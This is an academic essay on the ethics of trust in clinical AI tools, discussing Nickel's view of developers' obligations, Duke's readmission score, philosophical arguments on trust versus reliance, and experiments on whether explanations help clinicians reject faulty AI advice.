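The idea of discretion comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote *Discretion* for a Harvard discussion group in 1956, though it was not published until 2013. Shaw explains in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) that Hart saw discretion as a reasoned way of deciding that lies between choosing arbitrarily and applying a fixed rule. It is needed where nobody can write down the answer in advance, even if everyone can list the factors that matter. Medicine has many such questions. Nickel mentions choosing between two treatments when the evidence favours neither,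 and cases where several clinicians would do better to settle on one standard approach.

Hart's idea fits less well when a tool's output concerns a matter of fact, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days, because nobody has discretion over facts. For these questions Nickel relies on the norms of assertion, the standards that people accept when they state something as true. A colleague who says that a patient's potassium is dangerously high commits herself to having good grounds, and can't defend the claim later as a guess. Nickel argues that clinicians reasonably apply similar standards when a screen presents a risk prediction or a label on a scan as true.

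Duke's score estimates something factual, but the red marking also reflects a decision about which patients should get scarce help. Duke's staff exercised discretion in Hart's sense when they made that decision by choosing the cut-off. The software exercised none, since it only compares each score with that fixed cut-off.

### Trusting people through a tool

This is one reason to place the obligation on people. Nickel describes the tool as the *object* of the obligation and the developer as its *bearer*. A bridge is the object of an engineer's duty to keep it standing, but the bridge has no duties. Nickel's account can therefore accept the point, made in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* among other places, that technology has "neither free will nor obligations". (Whether it makes sense to trust such a thing at all is a separate dispute.)

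It is less obvious how a doctor can trust people she has never met and couldn't name. Nickel compares her to someone quarantined at home who receives repeated parcels and comes to trust whoever delivers them, without knowing whether it is one person or several. A second difficulty is that the doctor accepts the score because the tool produced it, not because she takes a programmer's word for it, and good programmers can produce a bad tool.

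Nickel answers that the clinician trusts both the tool and its developers. She sees the tool and gives it authority, and *through* it she trusts the more distant developers to make sure that it deserves that authority. He offers the imperfect analogy of a concert-goer who forms a judgment of a composer by hearing the music. The analogy shows how an attitude can pass through a thing to its maker, but it doesn't explain the obligation, because composers owe their audiences very little. The obligation has to come from the developer's invitation and the authority the clinician gives the tool.

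Clinicians seem to consider a tool's makers as well as the tool. In the studies covered by *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, patients and clinicians worried that companies would lie about or embellish their results, and many preferred tools developed by clinicians or research institutions. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) recommends thinking of trust in AI as trust in the relationships the AI mediates with developers, deployers and others.

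### Four questions about the readmission score

An obligation to deserve trust is hard to check directly. Nickel offers four questions for judging whether a clinician's trust in a particular tool is sound, and uses readmission tools as his example:

1. Over what question does the clinician give the tool authority?
2. Are there good reasons for giving it?
3. Are these reasons available to the clinician?
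4. Is the authority properly limited?

At Duke, a red score determines which patients a doctor should discuss with a case manager, and the two then decide together what help those patients get. Nickel's own example is a more ambitious tool, designed to identify the intervention most likely to keep a particular patient out of hospital. A Duke doctor who thinks that red identifies the patients who would benefit most from a follow-up visit is relying on the score for something it wasn't designed to show.

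The standard reason for giving a tool authority is that it makes fewer mistakes than the clinician would, which can be true even if nobody can see how it works. There are also good practical reasons, such as lower costs and more consistent decisions across a ward. Duke has a decent practical case, because extra help is scarce and a shared cut-off treats all wards alike. It also has some evidence of accuracy, because red patients had a higher return rate. But this doesn't show that the score is more accurate than an experienced nurse, so it better supports using the score to start a conversation than to overrule her.

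The score is weakest at giving clinicians access to these reasons. They might learn them through training, helping to design the tool, a colleague who coordinates technology, or the screen. Yet many Duke staff had not heard of the tool, and the screen gives only hints. Nickel observes that a percentage suggests a statistical comparison with similar patients, while colours and words such as "high" suggest that practical considerations played a part. But a doctor could easily see a red cell without realising that case managers are in short supply.

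Explaining each score would not solve this problem, though clinicians do value explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that 79% of survey respondents said understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. But Nickel warns against confusing the reasons for one output with the reasons for giving the tool authority. "Three admissions this year" may explain why a patient's score is high without telling the doctor how often high scores have been right.

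Clinicians may also not know what else a tool is used for. Nickel gives the example of hospital managers who use a clinical tool to compare doctors' performance, or the cost of each doctor's results. If managers counted how often each doctor sent home a patient with a red score, a doctor might trust the score to help her patients while it also provided evidence against her. She might then begin to keep patients with red scores in hospital to protect herself. Nickel holds that her trust is unsound if she doesn't know about the second use and would not endorse it. Under Baier's test for morally decent trust, each party's reasons for relying on the other must be able to survive being known. Her trust would also fail this test if the hospital needed to hide the comparison from her.

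Limits on a tool's authority can slip even when everyone starts with good intentions. Nickel lists three ways this happens: function creep, the gradual extension of a tool or its data to purposes for which nobody designed it, such as the performance ratings above; automation bias; and deskilling, where clinicians lose an ability because they no longer practise it. Duke's score formally has narrow authority, since it prompts a discussion and the doctor stays in charge, but the limits are weaker in practice. A doctor who treats green as proof that a patient is safe has extended the score's authority, because green doesn't establish safety. A tool can also influence doctors who are free to override it, because it can change which decisions their colleagues find reasonable. For example, a doctor may have to explain skipping the discussion for a red patient but not for a green one.

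### Evidence and sound trust

Nickel argued in 2011 that developers owe users evidence, and that building a reliable product and disclosing any known faults is not enough. He was writing about systems that diagnose or advise patients without a clinician in between.

He starts from the view that trust should rest on evidence of trustworthiness, not on how useful the trust would be. If a hospital will miss its adoption target unless nurses trust the score, it may have a reason to want their trust, but that doesn't make the score more reliable. He adds that a morally good decision has to be made for relevant reasons. He imagines Al, who must decide whether Betty should have surgery while she is unconscious. If Al tosses a coin and happens to choose correctly, he still hasn't acted well. To do better he needs information, and people who could easily give it to him act wrongly, other things being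 equal, if they don't. Makers of fruit juicers may have only a weak duty of this sort, but health care is different because its providers already have strong duties to help.

Nickel was discussing patients, but the argument applies at least as well to clinicians. A nurse who decides which patients get a follow-up call is in much the same position as Al, because she is choosing on behalf of someone else.

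Nickel argues that evidence can be simple enough for people who are too busy or sick to digest statistics. For example, a respected hospital that endorses a system stakes its reputation on it, which makes the system more likely to be good. He concedes that such signs have limits. A system's report on its own reliability is only as reliable as the system, and a general certificate for a depression test may not show that the test works for teenagers. But developers need only answer reasonable doubts, just as a waiter can call a coffee decaffeinated without investigating every way someone might have switched the pots.

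Voerman and Nickel (2016), in *Sound Trust and the Ethics of Telecare*, turned this into a two-part test. They studied web-based services that monitor and coach patients at home without a doctor as intermediary. Trust is sound if there are good reasons for it (the *backing* requirement) and the person trusts because of those reasons (the *basing* requirement). If a doctor trusts a score because the screen looks professional, and hasn't read the careful validation study on the hospital's intranet, her trust meets the backing requirement but not the basing requirement. If she trusts it because the training slides claimed 95% accuracy, when nobody had measured accuracy, she has based her trust on a reason with no backing.

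Signs of authority do not pass this test easily. Voerman and Nickel argue that a physician's endorsement has value only if the patient already has good grounds for trusting the physician and the physician's own reputation is at stake. A doctor who recommends a service but plans to blame the supplier if it fails is giving a false endorsement, which devalues real ones. The same would apply to a department head whose name appears on a tool's welcome screen. Voerman and Nickel also note that hospitals, insurers and governments have their own interests in such services, including lower costs and more billable treatments, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a service is good for patients. They conclude that designers should not simply aim for the most positive attitude possible regardless of how useful the system is.

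An international panel later took a similar position in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*. The panel defined trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific health care task, and agreed that people should promote only trust that is justified and well grounded.

### What the obligations require of an interface

Nickel's argument has fairly definite consequences for a screen like Duke's, though he does not provide a design checklist. If developers are responsible for the question that clinicians hand over, the screen should make clear what that question is, which "High risk" does not. A better label for a red score would be "Top quarter for readmission risk. About 1 in 4 return within 30 days. Discuss with case manager." This also shows the doctor that staffing helped set the cut-off, and what she should expect when she follows it.

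The reasons for relying on the tool should appear where clinicians will see them, since a validation report that nobody opens does not help meet the basing requirement. The most useful evidence is probably local. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that a tool "needs to prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". One line showing last quarter's results on the same ward would help show this.

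The screen should also show the tool's limits, particularly where clinicians are likely to overstep them. A note beside the green and yellow scores could say that about half of all readmissions come from patients with these scores. If managers can see how each doctor responds to the scores, the doctors should be told before they start using the tool, and again if managers' use of that information changes. Clinicians also need a way to report errors to someone who can fix them.

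Social cues look poor by this standard, though the argument does not rule them out. A friendly face encourages a nurse to hand over more authority but gives her no evidence that she should. A developer who adds one therefore takes on a larger obligation without doing anything to meet it.

The developer's obligation goes beyond designing the interface. Clear labels can't fix a score that has become inaccurate, so the developer must keep checking the score's accuracy after launch and withdraw it if necessary.

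### Does a warning label cancel the invitation?

Many developers would like to avoid this obligation by adding a disclaimer. If the readmission screen displays "For information only. Not a substitute for clinical judgment," and clinicians rely on the score anyway, perhaps that is their own responsibility.

*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) rejects this defence for chatbots that act as friends or partners. A financial adviser whose contract denies any fiduciary relationship still has obligations to her client, because her conduct led the client to depend on her. The designer must either make sure that the interaction can meet the expectations it creates or stop creating them. The same reasoning applies to clinical tools, although a nurse glancing at a coloured cell has professional training and is less exposed than a lonely person confiding in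 a chatbot every night. If the hospital expects a discussion for every patient marked red, a small-print instruction to use their judgment does not change what the hospital has led doctors to do.

It would be too strong, however, to say that warnings never matter. Baier thought that trust is proper only if the trusted party has had some chance to accept it, refuse it or warn the other person off. A developer can use that chance honestly. "This score does not take account of support at home" tells the nurse to keep one part of the question for herself, and so reduces what she hands over. The difference is whether the warning changes what a reasonable clinician would expect of the tool. A general disclaimer on a screen that otherwise encourages reliance probably doesn't. (What it achieves in court is a different matter.)

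### What developers owe patients

Nickel says the obligation is owed to the clinician, yet the patient bears most of the harm if the tool is wrong. The fiduciary tradition more naturally supports a duty to the patient, because it assigns duties to whoever exercises judgment over another person's welfare, and a readmission score affects the patient's welfare far more than the doctor's. But the patient may never have heard of the score, so she can hardly have trusted it.

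The hidden performance ratings show why a separate duty to the clinician matters. A score could be accurate and help every patient, yet still wrong doctors if managers secretly used it to judge them.

The duty to clinicians also cannot replace the duty to patients. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, start from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctors and patients choose treatment together in light of the patient's values. Doctors must therefore understand the patient's condition and why it may need treatment, have evidence they can trust, understand the benefits and risks, and explain them clearly enough for the patient to take part. A doctor who bases a recommendation on a tool she can't explain is asking the patient for blind trust. If a patient asks why he was sent home without a follow-up visit, and she can say only that the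 computer marked him green, he has nothing to discuss with her.

Clinicians can waive only some of the developer's obligations. A doctor may tell the developer that she is too busy for validation figures and is happy to follow the colours. That might release the developer from some of what it owes her, but not from what it owes her patients, who haven't agreed to any such waiver.

### Dividing the duty between vendor and hospital

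In his argument, Nickel uses "AI practitioners" for everyone who designs and deploys a tool, without specifying who must do what. Gundersen and Bærøe compare several ways of dividing the work. If AI output is treated like any other medical evidence, doctors are responsible once regulators have approved the tool, but they can't correct faults in a design process they never saw. If designers are expected to build the right values into the software, they make choices away from patient care, such as how many false alarms to accept to catch more disease. Gundersen and Bærøe prefer a collaborative model in which doctors help to design and evaluate tools, and designers help doctors to interpret them. When a technology would transform medical care, they want a wider public debate.

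Collaboration is sensible, but it can leave everyone assuming that someone else has checked. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* assigns responsibilities for trust to patients, clinicians, administrators, regulators and developers. It seems fairest to make each party answer for what it controls. Epic built the readmission model, so it should answer for how the model works and for telling hospitals when it changes. Duke chose the cut-off and decided what a red score should prompt, so it should answer for those choices, for training its staff and for any other use of the scores. A hospital also invites clinicians' trust when it installs a tool, because installing it lends the hospital's credibility to the tool. Clinicians in the Jordanian study wanted institutional endorsement before they would rely on a tool.

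Epic's limits on what Duke may publish about the model make it harder for Duke to give its doctors a full account, but the hospital is still obliged to tell them what it can. Duke had measured how often its patients flagged red came back, and it could put that figure on the screen without disclosing trade secrets. A hospital that can't get the evidence from the vendor or collect it itself can still choose not to install the tool.

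## Do these obligations depend on AI being something one can trust?

Nickel assumes that a clinician can trust a risk score and, through it, the people who made it. Several philosophers deny that anyone can trust software. If they are right, a nurse who says she trusts the readmission score is confused, and a developer's obligation to deserve her trust might seem to rest on the same confusion.

### Betrayal and disappointment

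Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by how people react when something goes wrong. A person is disappointed when her dishwasher stops working, but she feels betrayed and expects an apology when a friend agrees to look after her pets and then doesn't. The example comes from *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024).

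*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this contrast to argue that AI can't be an object of trust. When one person trusts another to do something, she is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent, and is vulnerable if they fail. AI can meet these conditions. But she may also feel betrayed by a failure, because she expects the other person to act out of goodwill or a commitment to her. Software isn't moved by the thought that a doctor is counting on it, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. The doctor can only predict what it will do from its past performance, which Ryan classes as reliance. He compares this to women who can rely on a sexist employer to treat them well, but don't trust him because he does so only for fear of legal sanctions.

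Ryan also thinks that talk of trustworthy AI does harm. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself, as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan objects that this treats the technology as a responsible party and makes it easier for companies to deny responsibility for what it does. A carmaker could blame a crash on the car's own decision, and a medical vendor could blame the algorithm for a missed case of sepsis. He would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

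But Ryan accepts that people can trust the companies that develop and use AI. In his account, eBay's customers rely on its software and trust the company. Duke's doctors could likewise rely on the readmission score while trusting Epic and the hospital. So his argument implies that doctors can't trust the tool itself, but it doesn't remove the obligations Nickel assigns to developers.

### Would reliance displace the doctor?

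In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Hatherley similarly concludes that people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and he relies on her to do so next week without trusting her. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, takes his worsening pain to the GP who has supported him for 15 years, whom he both relies on and trusts. Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise in the east, which is only reliance.

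Hatherley adds that if an AI's wrong diagnosis killed a patient, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He presents this as a limitation of AI, but it fits well with Nickel's view, which also puts the obligation on people rather than the tool.

Hatherley is mainly worried about patients. He argues that if tools outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to them. Patients will then depend on something that can neither care about them nor take the blame, and their relationships with doctors will become shallower.

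A tool's greater accuracy does not by itself mean that a clinician must defer to it. In the earlier hundred-patient example, the clinician was less accurate than the tool, but together they could outperform it if she kept enough of her own correct answers. Hatherley's worry does become more serious as tools improve, because doctors will have something to add in fewer cases.

### Trust as less checking

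In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi define trust without moral content, as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A pharmacist who recalculates only one in twenty of a tool's suggested chemotherapy doses trusts it much more than one who recalculates them all. The tool doesn't need goodwill to be trusted in this sense, and researchers can measure trust by counting checks.

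Ferrario and Loi distinguish three forms of trust. A pharmacist with *simple* trust relies on the tool without having considered whether she should. With *reflective* trust, she relies on it after assessing its reliability. With *paradigmatic* trust, experience has confirmed her earlier assessment and she no longer reopens the question. When she checks the tool less, Ferrario and Loi want her to do so because she justifiably believes it is trustworthy, and because its actual trustworthiness caused that belief. This requirement is close to Voerman and Nickel's test for sound trust.

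Ryan would call all this reliance rather than trust, and the disagreement is partly about words. But the account also shows a conflict between the clinician's trust and the patient's. Patients depend on a clinician and a tool working together, and they count partly on the clinician to keep checking the tool. Ferrario and Loi describe the result as an apparent paradox: to trust AI, the public must trust its users not to trust it completely.

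Suppose a dosing tool is wrong in 5 of every 100 orders, and a pharmacist who checks an order catches 60% of the errors. If she checks every order, two wrong doses reach patients. If a reassuring screen persuades her to check only one order in five, chosen at random, an average of 4.4 wrong doses reach patients, more than twice as many. But if the tool directs her to the fifth of orders that look unusual, and these contain four of the five errors, only 2.6 wrong doses get through. An interface can spare the pharmacist most of the checking with a modest loss of safety if it helps her choose which orders to check.

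### Relying on a tool nobody can see into

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that clinicians can have good reason to believe a tool's results without knowing how it reached them. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They too use the example of chemotherapy doses, where staff can believe that a dose is right because the system that calculated it is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

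They look for four signs of reliability:

- The developers have compared the software's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis suggests that the results aren't an artefact of how the developers built the model.
- The methods behind the tool have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts have evaluated the tool and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma also question whether explanations make a black box transparent. Suppose a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by pointing to the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the classifier. Language models raise a similar problem. Zohny (2025), in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, points out that AMIE, Google's system for clinical conversations, writes out step-by-step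 reasoning and cites guidelines. A doctor can usefully judge whether the written reasons are good, but she can't tell from the text whether they produced the recommendation.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say more of it is not always necessary, but later call it necessary though not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi quote both statements and think the first fits the theory better. They seem to be right, because if reliability is what justifies belief, a good enough track record should justify it without an explanation.

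Others think a track record leaves something out. *The epistemic cost of opacity*, published in 2025 under that title, argues that opacity can undermine doctors' knowledge even when a tool is reliable. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors who understand how a model arrived at its advice can decide whether to change their minds, and improve their practice in the process. A bare track record can't teach a doctor that. (Whether explanations do so in practice is a question for experiments.)

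A tool's track record at one hospital may also not hold at another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Even a well-justified belief doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe a tool that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but they act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. This partly answers Hatherley, because a tool that took over the prediction would still leave this decision to the doctor. A screen that showed only "Give antibiotics" would hide that decision. Durán and Jongsma think the screen should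 rank suitable treatments and reflect patients' different values.

### Intentions, commitments and unwelcome trust

*Intentional machines* (2022) defends trusting medical AI by pointing to the intentions that developers build into it, and proposes judging a tool by those intentions as well as by its reliability and competence. Two readmission tools could be equally accurate, but one built to save the hospital money might flag different patients from one built to find people who would struggle at home. A nurse therefore has good reason to ask what the designers were trying to achieve. Ryan could reply that she is then trusting the designers. That objection makes little difference to the interface, because she needs to know the tool's aim either way.

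Alvarado takes an intermediate position. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, he holds that the only trust suited to AI, if any, is "epistemic trust", which people give to a source only for its ability to provide information. A tool that deserved this kind of trust could present findings and figures, but a caring tone would be out of place.

In *Medical AI*, Mainz raises three objections to Hatherley. The first is that at least one philosophical account of trust allows AI to be trustworthy. The second is that even if that account is wrong, it matters little, because people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. The third is that trust does not in itself create moral obligations for whoever is trusted.

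The claim about obligations probably doesn't threaten Nickel's argument. If a woman silently trusts her neighbour to water her plants, he owes her nothing. Hatherley himself allows for such cases, giving the example of someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth. In both cases the trusted person has done nothing to encourage the trust, whereas a developer has. If Mainz is right, the developer's obligation comes from encouraging trust and not from the clinician's state of mind, which is largely what Nickel argued.

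Mainz's point about reliability is harder to accept without qualification, because hidden performance ratings would wrong doctors however reliable the score was.

De Proost and Pozzi leave open whether software can be trusted and ask about hospitals instead. Hawley argued that trust in individuals depends on commitments, and they extend this idea to institutions. On this approach, a hospital that adopts a tool makes its own commitments, and staff and patients can judge the hospital by whether it keeps them.

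### Who is to blame for a wrong dose?

Suppose a dosing tool displays the words "Your trusted partner in safe prescribing" to pharmacists, and over several months one pharmacist checks fewer and fewer doses. An update then makes the tool's doses too high for patients with poor kidney function. The developer notices but leaves the screen unchanged for two weeks, and a patient receives an overdose.

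| View of trust | What went wrong | What the screen should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trust AI (Ryan, Hatherley) | The greeting invited an attitude that makes no sense towards software | Drop the greeting, name the people responsible and make each dose easy to check |
| Trust is reduced checking (Ferrario and Loi) | The pharmacist checked less than the evidence justified | Prompt extra checks after the update, especially for patients with poor kidney function |
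| Reliability justifies belief (Durán and Jongsma) | The track record came from the old version | Show which version the figures describe |
| Trust includes expectations of the developer (Nickel) | The developer let down a pharmacist whose reliance it had encouraged | Warn her at once or withdraw the tool |

If trust is only reduced checking, the pharmacist appears to be at fault, because she is the one who stopped checking. Ferrario and Loi don't draw this conclusion, but their account covers only what she did, not what anyone owed her. A vendor could exploit this gap by arguing that professionals are responsible for deciding how much to check. Nickel's account makes it harder to blame only the pharmacist, because the developer encouraged her reliance and then withheld the news that would have changed it. Ryan's view also implicates the developer, since he holds companies responsible for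 the harm their products cause.

### Sorting mistakes without defining trust

Designers can avoid much of this dispute by classifying the ways in which trust goes wrong. The classification asks whether the clinician trusts the tool, whether the tool deserves it, and whether her reason is a sound one. This gives eight combinations, shown here for a pharmacist and a dosing tool:

| | Reason based on relevant evidence | Reason based on something irrelevant |
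|---|---|---|
| Trusts a good tool | She has seen it perform well in thorough local tests | It is convenient |
| Trusts a bad tool | Its advice matched the guidelines in one case | The advertising impressed her |
| Distrusts a good tool | It once suggested a dangerous dose | She is prejudiced against the company's founder |
| Distrusts a bad tool | Its developers tested it only on very different patients | She believes a baseless rumour about the company |

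Only two of the eight are sound: trusting the good tool because its tests were thorough, and distrusting the bad one because its tests were inadequate. Trusting a good tool because it is convenient may harm nobody today, but the same habit would lead the pharmacist to trust a bad tool later. In the terms of Voerman and Nickel's test, her trust has backing, but she hasn't based it on that backing.

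Different mistakes call for different changes to the screen. A pharmacist who judges a tool by a single case, good or bad, needs to see its whole record, while one who responds to advertising needs to see fewer slogans. Designers can't tell these pharmacists apart from usage logs, which record only whether someone accepted the advice.

The classification also discourages developers from treating low uptake as a problem with the users. De Proost and Pozzi criticise a similar tendency to treat Black patients' distrust of medical AI as a problem with the patients. One algorithm that US hospitals used to allocate care referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. A campaign to make those patients more trusting would have been misdirected, because the fault was in the algorithm.

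Someone still has to decide what makes a tool good, and that may depend on the patient. A dosing tool that works for adults but not for children belongs in both halves of the table, so the classification is best applied to one task and one group of patients at a time.

### When the doctor can't check either

The sceptics' advice to invite only checked reliance assumes that the clinician can check the tool. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, describe a "reliability gap" that opens when neither doctor nor patient can verify a tool's reliability. They agree with Ryan that AI itself can't be trusted, but argue that patients bridge the gap by trusting their doctor, who then vouches for a system she can't assess.

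Buhr and colleagues compare three uses of AI. A melanoma detector that highlights suspicious areas of skin leaves little gap, because a dermatologist can examine the same areas. A tool that predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress leaves a larger one, since nobody can confirm the forecast until years later. A therapy chatbot leaves the largest, because it works mostly without the doctor and its success with one patient is little evidence that it will help the next. They expect the patient to see a failure of the chatbot as the doctor's failure, but if the chatbot works very well, the patient may come to prefer it to the doctor.

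These are constructed cases, not observations of patients, and the melanoma example may be too optimistic. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment often misjudged lesions from images alone, so many of them could not have verified the tool's answer on the spot. A biopsy could verify it, but doctors won't biopsy every mole. There is some evidence that responsibility for errors matters to patients and physicians. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, trust was closely connected with how both groups dealt with accountability for errors.

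An instruction to "verify before use" is honest only if the doctor has some way to verify. She can't check a ten-year dementia forecast before using it, so in that case the instruction mainly makes it easier to blame her if the forecast is wrong. The screen would be more useful if it showed how many earlier forecasts came true, for which patients, and who checked.

### Obligations that survive every view

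Most of the obligations from Nickel's argument don't depend on anyone trusting software. A nurse who relies on a readmission score without trusting it still needs to know what it predicts, how often it is right and where it tends to fail. Durán and Jongsma's defence of opaque tools depends on this evidence, and so does Ferrario and Loi's distinction between justified and unjustified trust. The developer must also keep checking the tool and promptly report any deterioration, because a track record that no longer applies gives clinicians no reason to rely on the tool, whether or not they call that trust. A hospital that secretly uses a score to rate its doctors deceives them even if they never trusted the score.

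The ordinary duty not to mislead people about a product that can injure patients is enough to support these obligations. The reduced-checking account is compatible with that duty, though it does not itself create the obligations.

The nature of trust does affect whether a clinician can call a tool's failure a betrayal, and whether a developer may invite trust in the tool itself. Ryan and Hatherley consider that invitation always a mistake, while Nickel considers it acceptable if the developer lives up to it. A designer doesn't have to settle this before designing the screen, because she can invite reliance on the tool for a stated task and invite trust only in the people responsible for the tool. In the dosing tool, she would replace "Your trusted partner in safe prescribing" with something like "Our pharmacy team tested this version on 400 local orders in March. Not tested in children. Call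 the team to report a problem."

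## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

Developers can give clinicians reasons for relying on a tool by explaining each output. Clinicians, researchers and regulators have asked for such explanations, partly as a safeguard, because a doctor who can see why a tool recommends a dangerous dose should be better able to refuse it. Experiments have measured whether explanations change how much clinicians trust the tool or their own judgment, how often they reach the right answer, and how often they reject wrong advice. Only the last of these measures tests the safeguard directly, and fewer studies include it.

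### How an explanation could expose an error

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) compare checking a tool's reasons to debugging. Most experiments use one of four kinds of explanation.

Feature importance lists the factors that raised or lowered the tool's output. A common method, Shapley values, adds a factor to every combination of the others and averages the resulting changes. Suppose an insulin tool suggests 10 units for a typical patient, 14 if it uses only the patient's high blood glucose, 12 if it uses only body weight, and 18 if it uses both. Adding glucose raises the dose by 4 units without weight and by 6 with it, so glucose gets a score of +5. Weight gets +3 by the same method, and the two scores add up to the 8 extra units. If the list instead gave +5 to the patient's bed number, the doctor would have a good reason to refuse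 the dose.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a heat map shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not what it detected there. A dermatologist might learn that the edge of a mole mattered without learning whether the tool had treated the edge as smooth or ragged.

A tool can also show similar cases, such as past images with the same diagnosis, or generate a written justification for its conclusion. Both can look convincing even when the conclusion is wrong. If a tool misclassifies a harmless mole as a melanoma and retrieves similar images labelled "melanoma", the doctor sees real melanomas that resemble the mole.

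An explanation therefore has to differ when the advice is wrong, like the confidence mark in the earlier example, and the clinician has to notice the difference and act on it. Developers seldom test whether this happens. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images. Only three of those studies examined how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

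### When the explanation pointed to the fault

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations under favorable conditions in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

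The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations for the biased predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

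This is stronger evidence against the safeguard than a test with vague explanations would be, because the clue to the model's error was on the screen. But a clinician who sees a highlighted patch over bone still has to work out that the model is responding to the bone, and that bone has no bearing on whether the patient has pneumonia.

Explanations also made little difference in an experiment on treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 sepsis cases each. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no extra information, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of important features.

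The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and several commented that the features listed in the explanations seemed physiologically implausible.

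Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so this experiment measured influence, not accuracy. An unchanged average, like an acceptance rate, also can't show whether doctors got better at telling good suggestions from bad.

The 2024 eye-tracking study addressed this problem by making some of the advice unsafe. Nineteen intensive care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulation suite, with a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and then confirmed or changed them. They wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

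The doctors' gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, and the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from unsafe advice than from safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), so they may have recognised a dangerous dose without needing to know the reasons for it. For fluids, the final doses were a similar distance from safe and unsafe advice.

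### More confidence, little more accuracy

Later experiments in medical imaging suggest that the prediction provides most of the benefit. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images unaided, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the estimate, and 14.3 days with both. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it.

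Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. They did not significantly change trust in the model, and agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00. Designers therefore could not have inferred greater trust from these clinicians' greater confidence.

Nicolson and colleagues also counted how often each person relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or didn't when it was worse. This measure of appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but the increase was again not significant. With explanations on screen, under-reliance was still more than twice as common as over-reliance.

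Clinicians varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate with explanations and some less. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, whereas in the prescribing study ratings of usefulness did not predict behaviour. But age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have chosen in advance which staff should see explanations. These patterns need to be replicated, because the study had only ten participants and used a task that sonographers do not normally do by eye.

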